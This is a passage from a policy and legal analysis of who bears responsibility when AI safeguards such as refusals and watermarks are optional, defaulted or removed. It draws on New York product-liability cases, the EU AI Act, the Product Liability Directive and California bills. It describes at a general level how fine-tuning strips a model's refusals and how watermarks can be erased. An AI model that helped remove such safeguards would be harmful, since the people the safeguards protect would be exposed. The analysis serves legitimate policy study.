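Many owners didn't know their set had a V-chip. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *TV, kids, V-chips*, more than 80% of the 800 parents in the survey either had no set with a V-chip or didn't know whether they had one. Since 40% did own one, roughly half of the owners must not have known. Among those who knew, more than a third used it. Better publicity might have raised use a lot, though probably not to a majority.

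Parents who didn't use the chip may still have controlled what their children watched. More than half of the parents had used the ratings to decide what their children could watch, which doesn't require the chip. The Technology Liberation Front (2007), a blog sceptical of regulation, pointed to other Kaiser surveys in which almost all parents had household rules about media. A parent who is in the room and can change the channel may not need an automatic block.

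Later surveys differed in tone and numbers. In one reported by Time, 69% of parents knew that new televisions had a V-chip and 83% were satisfied with the chip and other blocking tools. Time was sceptical of both this survey and a less favourable one from Kaiser. Satisfaction is also weak evidence of use, because a parent can be content with a tool they have never needed.

### Two-step verification before and after it became the default

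Google made the opposite choice with two-step verification, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a tap on a phone, after a user enters a password. Fortune (2021) reported that Google had spent several years encouraging people to switch it on. In 2021 the company decided to enrol 150 million accounts automatically by the end of the year, and it made the feature compulsory for YouTube creators.

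*Making you safer with 2SV*, a company blog post (Kim, 2022), reports that by February 2022 Google had switched on two-step verification for more than 150 million people, and that compromised accounts fell by 50% "among those users". If that is right, the default greatly increased coverage and also reduced harm.

It is unclear what Google compared. Kim's wording suggests that the same accounts were compromised half as often as before, but SC Magazine understood that enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as accounts that were not enrolled. If SC Magazine is right, part of the difference could come from which accounts Google chose to enrol. Google did not disclose how many accounts had been compromised, as Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* noted.

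Google's post also omits the share of people who had switched the feature on voluntarily and the share who switched it off after Google enrolled them. Without these figures, readers can't calculate how much of the improvement came from people accepting the default.

### How far options, defaults and licence terms can be expected to work

The V-chip is in some ways an easier case for an optional safeguard than a watermark, because parents who program it protect their own children, while a watermark mostly benefits strangers. But an invisible watermark needs no programming by the user and doesn't interrupt them. App makers who know about it might therefore accept it more readily than parents accepted the V-chip.

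A default should work best on people who don't care either way. That probably includes most customers of an invitation app, few of whom would search the settings for an invisible watermark to disable. A default would do little to stop someone who runs Heretic, because they have already decided to remove the safeguard. An AI default may also achieve less than Google's did, since people who keep two-step verification on are protecting themselves. There appears to be no field study comparing the same AI safeguard as an option and as a default.

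Licence terms inform people less effectively than either, because they often disappear before an application reaches its users. They may still be useful against a company that can be identified and located and has something to lose. A developer can sue such a company or end its access, and a hosting site can cite the licence when it removes a model. Existing studies count missing terms but don't show how often developers enforce the remaining ones or whether enforcement changes anyone's behaviour.

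Companies already hold some of the missing data. OpenAI can count the teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, and an image service can count the customers who pay to remove its label. Nobody keeps such records for models that people run on private computers, so estimates of what people do with them will probably keep coming from public repositories, download counts and occasional internet scans.

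## Who is responsible when someone else removes a safeguard

Courts were deciding who should pay for a missing safeguard long before AI models could be downloaded. Factories cut holes in machine guards, shops take guards off, and customers decline safety equipment that costs extra. Someone then gets hurt and sues the manufacturer. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, has decided a series of such cases, and its rules for machines can be tried out on an AI model whose refusals have been removed.

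In the United States, an injured person can usually claim that a product had a manufacturing flaw, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. New York courts decide whether a design is defective by weighing its dangers against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer. Manufacturers can be strictly liable for defects, which means the injured person does not have to prove carelessness, but if someone else changed the product after the sale, judges still have to decide whether it was defective.

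### A hole in a safety gate

The leading case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980). A factory bought a machine that moulded plastic behind a safety gate with a clear window. The machine would not run while the gate was open. The factory wanted to mould beads onto a continuous cord, which the gate made impossible, so it cut a hole about 6 by 14 inches in the window. In 1971, the machine closed on the hand of Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old who had worked there for three weeks, after his hand went through the hole.

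The manufacturer knew what its customer was doing because its representatives had seen identical machines with holes in their gates at the factory shortly before the sale. It refused to change its design. According to the dissenting judge, either of two simple changes would have made the $28,000 machine safe for this work. One cost $200 and the other $400 to $500.

The jury assigned 40% of the liability to the manufacturer, but the Court dismissed the claim. It held that a manufacturer must design a product that is safe when sold, but is not responsible if someone else then substantially modifies it and destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". The Court thought any other rule would make manufacturers liable for all injuries involving their products. The dissenting judge compared the sale to handing a loaded gun to a boy, and argued that the manufacturer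 should at least have warned the workers.

### Guards that come off and guards that wear out

Pablo Lopez was driving a forklift in a warehouse when a large roll of paper fell on his head and paralysed him. The forklift had come with an overhead guard, but his employer had removed it. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1985), the New York Appellate Division refused to dismiss his claim against the manufacturer. The guard was easy to remove and the forklift was more versatile without it, so the court wanted a jury to decide what uses the manufacturer had intended.

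In *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc.* (1986), the New York Court of Appeals agreed with the lower court. It distinguished the earlier case about the hole in the safety gate because there was evidence that the manufacturer had purposely built this forklift to work without its guard. Both courts decided only that removing the guard did not automatically end the case, not that the manufacturer was liable.

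A safeguard can also fail without anyone meaning to remove it. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), the New York Court of Appeals considered a post-hole digger with a plastic shield over its rotating parts. The shield broke up after a few years of heavy use on a grape farm. The farmer took it off and did not replace it because he expected a new one to break too. He later lent the digger to a friend, whose 16-year-old stepdaughter caught her jacket in the rotating shaft and lost her right arm.

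A new shield would have cost $40 and taken at most half an hour to fit. The jury still assigned only 30% of the fault to the farmer and about two-thirds to the companies that made, distributed and sold the machine. The Court upheld the verdict of roughly $8.8 million. It reasoned that the shield no longer worked when the farmer removed it, so he had not bypassed a working safeguard. An engineer had admitted that the shield sometimes touched the ground in field tests, but nobody had tested whether it could withstand that contact.

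The Court held that if a shield may have been badly designed, the manufacturer cannot automatically escape liability because the shield was missing. It did not require manufacturers to build shields that last forever. The dissenting judge thought the farmer was plainly more to blame, since he had ignored prominent warnings not to run the machine without its shields.

### Warning people about the missing guard

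In 1993 Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old who had been in his job for a week, lost his hand and lower forearm in a supermarket's meat grinder. The manufacturer, Hobart, had riveted a guard to the grinder, but the supermarket had removed it. The machine had no warning against using it without the guard. Hobart had begun putting such warnings on new grinders in 1962 and later learned that other customers were removing their guards.

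The New York Court of Appeals held in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1998) that a manufacturer may be liable for failing to warn about a modification even when the *Robinson* rule defeats a claim about the design. Warning people about a foreseeable modification is much easier than designing a product that nobody can modify.

A federal appeals court then upheld the finding against Hobart. It reasoned that even if everyone knows a meat grinder is dangerous, a new worker may not know that guards exist and that the grinder should never run without one. The financial consequences for Hobart were limited because the jury had assigned it 5% of the liability and the supermarket 95%. A second jury later decided that Liriano himself bore a third of the responsibility.

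Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, criticised the federal court for letting the jury infer that a warning would have prevented the accident, even though Liriano could not read English. Both were lawyers, one of them in-house at the manufacturer 3M. Their objection is a good argument against blaming his injury on the missing label, but a weaker one against requiring warnings in general, since a colleague might have read the label to him.

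### Safety equipment that the buyer declined

Of these cases, *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (New York Court of Appeals, 1999) is the most similar to one involving an optional AI safeguard. A school bus reversed into Concetta Scarangella, a driver for the company that owned it. The manufacturer had offered a reversing alarm, but the company had declined it because the noise might annoy the neighbours, and told its drivers to sound the horn instead.

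The manufacturer won. As the New York Court of Appeals' *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc* later restated the rule, a product is not defective for lacking optional safety equipment if three conditions are met:

1. The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and is actually aware that the equipment is available.
2. The product is not unreasonably dangerous without the equipment in some normal circumstances of use.
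3. The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of going without it, given how the buyer plans to use the product.

*Fasolas*, decided in 2019, concerned a man who rented a small loader and died when a tree came through its open cab. The rental company had not bought an optional door kit costing $800 to $1,000. Lower courts had refused to apply the rule to rental companies, partly because the person who declined the kit would never be in danger. The Court disagreed, noting that many buyers choose equipment for other people to use, as the bus company's president had done, and it ordered a new trial.

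Whether the buyer actually knew a safeguard was available matters a great deal. In another case about a reversing alarm, published by New York State courts, an employer testified that he "didn't know" the alarm was available when he bought his truck, and this was enough to put the manufacturer's defence in doubt.

### The same tests applied to a model's refusals

| What happens | Closest case | Likely consequence under New York's rules |
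|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a model's weights to remove its refusals | *Robinson* | The developer is not responsible for the change |
| The developer offers a setting that turns refusals off | *Lopez* | A jury may decide whether the model was reasonably safe without them |
| Ordinary fine-tuning weakens the refusals | *Hoover* | The developer may share liability if the refusals were badly designed |
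| The developer knows that fine-tuning weakens refusals but tells nobody | *Liriano* | The developer may be liable for failing to warn |
| An app maker declines a content filter offered with the model | *Scarangella* | The developer is protected if the app maker understood the choice |

Lawyers could argue over whether publishing a model's weights is more like selling the moulding machine or the forklift. A claimant would say that developers release weights so that people can change them, and that refusals are easy to remove. In *Lopez*, the New York Appellate Division gave weight to how easily the guard could be removed.

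A developer could reply that it built the model to be adapted, not to be used without refusals. The forklift's manufacturer designed the guard to be removable, whereas the refusals can be removed only because everything in the weights can be changed. I expect most judges would find this persuasive when someone strips the refusals on purpose. *Hoover* is a more serious threat to developers because they expect customers to do harmless fine-tuning.

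A clear warning would help the developer. In its model card for gpt-oss-120b, for example, OpenAI tells businesses that they may need to add their own safeguards to match those on its hosted models. A more specific warning would tell them to retest the model's refusals after any fine-tuning.

### Where the comparison with machinery breaks down

The moulding machine, the forklift and the bus were physical goods that somebody bought. US courts have not settled whether software is a product for the purposes of strict liability. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated Character.AI's chatbot app as a product and let design claims against the company proceed, but other judges need not follow her. Strict liability also generally applies only to commercial sellers, and developers give open weights away. A company that gives weights away to promote its paid services might still count as a commercial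 distributor.

The reasoning in *Scarangella* depends on a buyer who can sensibly weigh the risks. A bus company has reasons to care about its drivers, and a rental company has reasons to care about its customers. An anonymous person who downloads a model to commit fraud understands the risk and intends the harm, so leaving the decision about safeguards to that person does not protect anyone.

Deliberate crime also complicates causation. Courts often treat a stranger's crime as the real cause of an injury, which frees whoever made the crime possible from liability. They are less willing to do so if the danger of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Developers train models to refuse because some people will ask for help with crimes, so a claimant could argue that the crime was the very danger the developer should have guarded against.

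A single altered model can also spread to thousands of computers, whereas a hole in one gate endangers the workers at one factory. This strengthens the worry in *Robinson* about open-ended liability, because one release could expose a developer to claims over copies it has never seen.

Robinson probably sued the manufacturer because workers' compensation law often bars employees from suing their employers. The Court sympathised but held that the lack of a remedy against one party is no reason to make another pay. Someone harmed by a model that an anonymous person altered is in a similar position and, under this reasoning, may have nobody to sue.

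### When a modifier becomes the provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models and adopt a copyright policy, among other duties. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Someone who modifies another company's model may become a provider too, under conditions the European Commission set out in guidelines published in July 2025.

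A modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission compares amounts of computing. The modifier counts as a provider if

*computing used for the modification* > ⅓ × *computing used to train the original model*

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A modifier that reaches the threshold becomes a provider, but its duties cover only the modification, so it might have to document its own training data but not the original developer's. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold.

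The threshold is a reasonable way to find companies that have built something close to a new model, but a poor way to tell whether a safeguard is gone, because removing refusals takes very little computing. The Commission's figure is only indicative, so regulators could try to argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk. But a modifier who relied on the published threshold would have a strong counterargument.

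Under a separate rule with no computing threshold, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

### What the EU's code asks before an open-weight release

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025 and separate from the later code on marking AI content, has a safety chapter for models with systemic risk. Signatories promise safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and they must take into account how they plan to release the model.

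This comes close to a duty of tamper resistance. If a developer relies on a dangerous model's refusals to justify releasing it, and an afternoon of fine-tuning removes those refusals, the developer should not be able to call them adequate for an open-weight release. The same refusals might be adequate on a hosted model that customers cannot retrain. The code doesn't prohibit open weights or specify how much fine-tuning a safeguard must withstand.

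Signatories must also protect a model's weights from theft, but only until they publish or securely delete them. Meta declined to sign the code, but it must still meet the AI Act's requirements for any model with systemic risk and show in some other way that it does.

### The Product Liability Directive

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but compensation for victims comes mainly from other laws. Member states must write the EU's new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet.

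Under the directive, an individual can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data, but not for purely financial losses. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link. Courts can presume some of these when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is treated as its manufacturer. Product safety rules may define what counts as substantial. If they don't, a modification is substantial when it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

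This definition can have the odd effect of favoring careless AI developers over careful ones. Suppose a careful developer's risk assessment predicts that fine-tuning for customer service will weaken a model's refusals. A business that then fine-tunes the model this way may not have made a substantial modification, because the developer foresaw the change. A developer that never considered the problem could more easily argue that the business had become the manufacturer.

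The original manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, but not if the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within its control. This includes modifications it "authorises or consents to". An open licence that expressly permits fine-tuning looks like authorisation. But under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of another component merely by making it technically possible. Courts may decide that general permission to modify a model is not consent to every particular change.

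The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in it, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. A university that publishes a model for research would probably be exempt. Under the preamble, software is commercial if it is supplied for a price, or for personal data used for more than improving the software. This doesn't settle whether a company is exempt when it gives away weights to attract customers to its paid cloud service. A model whose licence restricts who may use it might not count as free and open-source.

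### California's vetoed bill and the law that followed

California's SB 1047 would have made developers partly responsible for other people's modifications. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned one using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million would have become the developer of a new covered model. Fine-tuning below either threshold would have produced a "covered model derivative". The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent both the original model and its derivatives from causing critical harm.

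Critical harm meant events such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. Before release, developers would also have had to consider how people might modify the model to cause such harm. For an open-weight developer, this is almost the opposite of the *Robinson* rule, because reasonable care would have included accounting for foreseeable tampering. This duty would not have made the developer liable for every copy whose safeguards someone removed.

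SB 1047 also contained a capability duty. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down fully. In the final text, this duty covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so developers would not have had to recall weights from other people's computers. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in risky settings.

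A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers (more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must notify the state of critical safety incidents. The threshold for a frontier model is again 10²⁶ operations, including any computing the developer uses to modify an earlier model. A business that lightly fine-tunes someone else's model does not become a frontier developer.

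As enacted, SB 53 contains no shutdown duty and no duty of care for derivative models. Releasing weights counts as deploying a model, so a developer that releases them must explain its risk assessment. The law sets no minimum standard for how long refusals must last, but a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework. A large developer may therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less in that framework.

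### The federal proposals of late 2026

Members of the US Congress proposed several bills on AI safety and liability in autumn 2026, none of which is law. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. In October, Wu (2026) described Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

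The SAFE AI Act goes further. Its three sponsors announced an outline in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) on 19 November and followed it with a discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the draft with two other bills:

| Bill | Before release | Binding federal safety standards |
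|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies test models, and the Commerce Secretary can block release | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | The government must approve advanced models, with testing by independent organisations | Approval itself is compulsory |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations evaluate models, and the government can block dangerous ones | No |

These powers matter most for open weights, which nobody can recall after release. How useful the powers are depends on whether the evaluators also test models with their refusals removed. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not mention open-weight or modified models.

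The SAFE AI Act draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That clearly covers an AI agent that deletes a stranger's files by mistake. It less clearly covers a model whose refusals someone has stripped to write malware, since that model does what its user intends. A court would also have to decide whether a model is still the developer's after someone else has fine-tuned it. SB 1047 resolved this by defining derivatives, and a federal law would need a similar definition to avoid years of argument.

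According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, unlike the Senate proposal from September.

### A shop's chatbot that loses its refusals

Suppose an online shop that sells cleaning products downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on 20,000 polite customer conversations to make a chatbot. The original model refused to recommend mixing cleaning products. The fine-tuned model recommends a mixture that gives off poisonous gas, and a customer who tries it ends up in hospital. The shop had checked the chatbot's tone and its answers about deliveries, but not whether it still refused dangerous requests.

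In New York, the customer's best claim is against the shop, for negligence. The shop could have put the same dangerous questions to the model before and after fine-tuning, which would have cost very little. If the court accepts that the model is a product, the customer could also sue the developer. The developer would cite *Robinson* and argue that the shop changed a safe product, while the customer would cite *Hoover* and argue that the refusals wore out in the kind of use the developer encouraged.

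The result would probably depend on testing and warnings. A developer would be in a good position if it had measured how ordinary fine-tuning affected the model's refusals, published the figures and told customers to test again, but not if it had advertised the model as safe and easy to customise. If the developer had also offered a free content filter, it could try to rely on *Scarangella*, but a shop that did not realise its model had changed could hardly have weighed the risk of going without the filter.

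**The EU's AI Act.** The shop would become the provider of the model if its training used more than a third as much computing as the developer's. A common estimate of training computing is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, a third of which is 2.4 × 10²³. If the shop's conversations average 500 tokens and it trains on each one once, it uses about 4.8 × 10¹⁷, so it would need 500,000 times as much to reach the threshold. The shop is still the provider of the chatbot as an AI system. That gives it some duties, such as telling customers that they are talking to a machine, but no general duty to preserve the refusals.

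Under the **Product Liability Directive**, the shop is probably liable as the manufacturer of a defective product if it launches the chatbot after 9 December 2026, even if it acted carefully. The developer may be liable too if it released the model commercially after that date. The customer could argue that the model was defective from the start because foreseeable fine-tuning could remove its refusals. The directive excuses defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but researchers have been publishing evidence of this weakness since 2023. If both companies are liable, the customer can recover the full amount from either.

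**California.** SB 1047 would not have helped the customer, because the model is far too small and one poisoning is not a critical harm. For the same reasons, SB 53 doesn't cover the case. SB 1000 has a procedure for dealing with licensees who disable a watermark, but California has no equivalent for licensees who disable refusals. The developer could therefore learn what had happened and have no duty under these laws to contact the shop. The customer would have to rely on ordinary liability law.

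The bad advice was certainly unintended, but under the draft of the federal SAFE AI Act the customer would also have to show that the advice is an "action", that a customer of the shop is a third party, and that the fine-tuned model is still the developer's. A general duty of care, like the one Senate negotiators discussed in September, might suit this case better, because a court could then ask directly whether the developer should have tested, before publishing the weights, that the model's refusals would hold up under ordinary fine-tuning.

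## Arguments for requiring the capability and for requiring the result

SB 1000 had no registered opponents when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill in June 2026, but three groups made their support conditional on different changes. TechNet thought the bill held AI developers responsible for too much of what their customers do. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED) wanted to keep visible labels. Disability Rights California feared that compulsory marks would harm people who speak with the help of AI.

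Almost everyone in that debate favoured marking AI content. They disagreed about how far a developer's duty should extend after release and whether anyone should be free to refuse the mark.

### The argument for requiring only the capability

Someone who thinks a developer's duty should end once a safeguard is available can argue as follows:

1. The law should not require the impossible.
2. Developers do not control what other people do with a system after release.
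3. If developers had to guarantee the result anyway, they would stop releasing open weights.
4. Some people have good reasons to do without a safeguard.

Different groups defend different parts of this argument, and few of them would accept its conclusion for every safeguard.

### Duties that nobody can meet

Almost everyone agrees that a law should not demand the impossible. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under certain assumptions, a determined attacker can erase any watermark, and removing a model's refusals can cost a few dollars. If a law treated every removal of a safeguard as a breach by the developer, nearly all developers of open-weight models would be in breach.

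This rules out little besides guarantees. Even if no watermark survives every attack, a watermark can survive resizing, and a law can require this. In the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), the Legislature describes its aim as information that is "resilient to common transformations to the extent technically feasible over time".

Courts also sometimes make people pay for harm they could not have prevented. A company that clears land with explosives may have to pay for a neighbour's cracked walls however careful it was, because it chose to do something dangerous for profit. A legislature could treat AI developers the same way. But the explosives company knows how many jobs it does and can add the expected cost to its prices, while a developer that gives away model weights charges nothing for them and does not know how many copies exist. The impossibility of preventing every harm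 is therefore a good reason not to make that developer guarantee the result, but a weaker reason to exempt a company that sells access to a generator it hosts.

### Control over other people's systems

TechNet objected that developers could be liable for their customers' content despite having "no knowledge of, control over, or intent regarding the specific content produced". It also complained that the bill left developers to police their licensees, and asked for duties that apply to licensees directly.

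WITNESS (2026) gave the best answer in an August letter to the bill's author, arguing that a developer's own compliance "protects no one" once a licensee has modified the system to drop its marks. The draft then before the Legislature required the developer to terminate that licensee's authorisation within 72 hours. WITNESS called termination the only tool that could stop the licensee.

This argument is persuasive when the licensee is an identifiable company under contract, such as a greeting-card company. The developer cannot inspect every picture the company makes, but it can threaten to end the contract. That threat doesn't work against someone who downloaded the weights anonymously.

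GitHub, which joined Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face and Mozilla in a coalition on the bill, argued that the law already covers developers who modify and deploy AI systems. It probably does cover anyone who offers a modified generator to the public, but not someone who runs one at home.

The notice procedure that the Legislature adopted weakens TechNet's objection, because a developer with little control over a licensee can still report the licensee to the Attorney General, who has more control over it.

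### Open weights under a strict duty

Suppose a law made developers pay $5,000 for each copy of their image models altered so that it no longer marks its output. If 2,000 people made such copies of a free model, its developer would owe $10 million. The developer could not limit the number of these copies, and an insurer would struggle to set a premium. The developer could avoid the risk only by keeping the model's weights private.

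None of the marking laws in California, the EU, China or India works this way, so the argument is mostly about possible future laws. Opponents of earlier bills have made similar predictions. According to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, a group of startups warned that the shutdown requirement in SB 1047 could act as a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". The bill's final text largely addressed this objection by requiring developers to shut down only copies they controlled. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's goals but wanted changes to protect the open-source community.

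The dispute over SB 1000 was narrower and concerned licences. GitHub argued that developers can build on each other's work without fear of losing permission because open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, and that a duty to revoke them would undermine this. The coalition wanted California to follow the EU's Code of Practice, under which developers using open licences need only alert users in the documentation.

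Other free software advocates disagreed. In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, published by the Software Freedom Conservancy, Kühn (2026) replied that the widely used AI systems in question are not open source anyway. He added that permissive licences such as MIT let a distributor impose extra terms, so a developer could add one about marking. The GPL, which requires people to share modified versions under the same licence, already ends for anyone who violates it. WITNESS found this analysis persuasive.

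Kühn is probably right that a developer could write a suitable term into the licence for a new release. But the model would then lack a standard licence that other businesses recognise, and the new term would not bind people who already hold copies under the old licence. His point about open source also matters less than it seems, because an image model with an irrevocable licence raises the same problem even if its training data is secret. The conflict shrank when the Legislature let developers send a notice instead of terminating a licence.

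Uncertainty over whether a durable mark is "technically feasible" in an open-weight generator remains a problem. Since SB 1000 removed the user threshold, students who publish image generators face this question too, and they usually can't pay lawyers to answer it as a large company can. Some may decide not to publish, and it would be hard to count the models withheld for this reason.

### People with reasons to refuse a mark

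People with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy may use an AI voice in place of natural speech to say their own words. Disability Rights California warned the committee that labelling this speech "risks mischaracterizing human-authored speech as synthetic content" and could reveal that the speaker has a disability.

Senator Becker, the bill's author, worried that an outright exemption would help people evade the law. His June draft instead required marks to state whether the system was designed primarily as assistive technology. The final Act exempts these systems until 2029 and then requires the statement. The statement may resolve half of the complaint by correcting the impression that a bot is speaking, but it will worsen the other half by letting anyone with a suitable detector infer that the speaker probably has a disability.

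Privacy is a broader concern. California's marks do not have to name the user, but they include the time and a unique identifier, which a company might be able to match with its account records. Someone who uses AI to disguise faces in protest footage might reasonably prefer to leave no traceable information. Users can also choose to embed personal information, but a verification tool may display it only after they consent to a notice warning that nobody can retract it from copies already in circulation.

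A business may also have a less sympathetic reason for refusing to mark its AI-generated advertisements, which is that it expects readers to trust them less. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, cites a 2025 study by Raptive which found that reader trust fell by half where AI content was involved. Customers have reason to want the mark because of that same distrust.

These examples support exemptions for particular people and uses. Letting everyone opt out would protect the person with ALS, but it would also let the advertiser and the fraudster opt out.

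### The argument for requiring the result

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Harm depends on the safeguards present in use.
2. Developers can foresee that other people will remove or lose safeguards.
3. Developers can often prevent this more cheaply than anyone else.
4. A duty that people meet only on paper reassures the public falsely.

Its conclusion is that someone should answer for the result, and that this should often be the developer.

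### What reaches the viewer

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) says that marking benefits everyone likely to encounter AI content, along with journalists, researchers, platforms and others who help people trust what they see. These groups benefit only if someone uses the marking function.

A mark does not prevent harm by itself, though, because a viewer has to see it, believe it and care. A marked deepfake can still humiliate the person it depicts, and an AI-generated party invitation deceives nobody even without a mark. A duty to mark content is therefore only loosely related to preventing harm, and a duty to be able to mark it is even less closely related. With a duty to mark, an inspector can at least check whether a picture has a mark.

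Refusals are more directly connected to the harm they are meant to prevent. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon withholds help from that user, if it had any useful help to give.

### Removal that developers can foresee

Researchers have shown since 2023 that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so a developer can foresee that this will happen. But under New York's *Robinson* rule, foreseeing a substantial modification does not make a manufacturer responsible for it. A developer may know that someone will remove its model's refusals without knowing who will do it or how to stop them.

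Foreseeability better supports duties that a developer can perform before release, such as warning customers and testing how ordinary fine-tuning affects refusals. Neither guarantees that the safeguards will work, but a business that adapts the model would at least know what to check.

### The cheapest place to prevent a loss

Suppose a developer could build a good watermark into its image model for $100,000, and each app maker would otherwise spend $5,000 adding one. The developer's solution is cheaper if more than 20 apps use the model, and with 1,000 apps it saves $4.9 million. The EU's Code reflects this reasoning. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage model developers to add watermarks so that businesses using their models can comply more easily.

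A downstream business may not know that AI has altered its content, in which case it can hardly mark or disclose the alteration. According to PPC Land, the outdoor retailer REI said in June 2026 that Meta had enrolled it in an AI advertising tool without its knowledge. The tool altered a supplier's photograph, and an advertisement with a visibly deformed bicycle ran on Instagram for about a week.

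But the maker of the editing software is sometimes better placed than the AI developer to prevent a loss. WITNESS reviewed provenance records on major platforms and found that edits that broke a record without creating a replacement were among the most common causes of loss. The editing software can write the replacement, while the original developer may never see the edit. WITNESS asked California to require updated marks when an AI system crops or resizes marked content, but the final Act has no such rule.

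There may be no cheap way to prevent someone from deliberately removing a safeguard. Making the developer responsible when this happens mainly decides who pays for any resulting harm.

### Safeguards that reassure falsely

WITNESS argues that if only some AI content is marked, the public will learn that marks are unreliable. Whether partial marking helps or misleads depends on what viewers infer when they see no mark.

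Suppose a viewer sees 1,000 pictures, half of them AI-generated, and assumes that every unmarked picture is real. If 40% of the AI-generated pictures are marked, 300 of the 800 unmarked pictures are AI-generated, so the viewer is wrong about 38% of them. If 90% are marked, only 50 of the 550 unmarked pictures are AI-generated, and the viewer is wrong about 9%. With no marks, the viewer would be wrong about half the pictures but would have much less reason to assume that unmarked pictures are real.

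A law that seems to cover all AI-generated pictures but results in marks on only 40% of them could mislead people. This risk exists whether the law requires a capability or a result, because people break result duties too. Telling the public honestly how many pictures have marks might do as much to prevent false confidence as a stricter duty.

Becker objects to visible labels because viewers may make the same inference, that a picture without a label is real. CITED argued for keeping the labels as the most accessible way for consumers to identify AI content quickly. Becker's objection also applies to the notices that large platforms must show from January 2027, since viewers may still treat a picture without a notice as real.

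Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, warned that too many overlapping labels and legal disclosures could make it harder for people to get clear context. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, expressed nearly the same concern, though both companies signed the code. This concern is a reason for platforms to use one consistent notice, but it does little to support making the underlying machine-readable marks optional.

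Marks can also be false. The Assembly committee described how someone could forge one without copying a watermark, by feeding a real photograph into an image generator and getting back the same photograph with a mark. A strict duty to mark every output would require that mark. California and the EU reduce the problem by exempting minor edits, but a generator may not be able to detect that it has reproduced a photograph almost exactly.

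### Designs between a capability and a guarantee

| Design | Failure it addresses | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard on by default | People never find the setting or think about it | Repeatedly prompt users to switch it off, or sell an unmarked version as a separate product |
| Action on knowledge | A developer ignores a licensee that it knows has disabled the safeguard | Avoid finding out, for example by having no address for complaints |
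| Checks at hosting sites | Stripped models are easy to find and install | Upload a generator that marks only test pictures, or use another site |
| Tested minimum removal cost | Amateurs can remove the safeguard in minutes | Test only against attacks that the safeguard resists |
| Published persistence rates | The safeguard exists but rarely survives | Choose easy files and check them early |
| Release conditions that tighten with capability | Nobody can recall the weights of a dangerous model | Test the model half-heartedly, or stop just below a threshold |

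A duty to act on known problems works better if developers can't easily stay ignorant of them. A law could require developers to accept complaints, and it could count a detailed, credible complaint as knowledge of the problem. Developers would need some time to investigate, because competitors could file false complaints.

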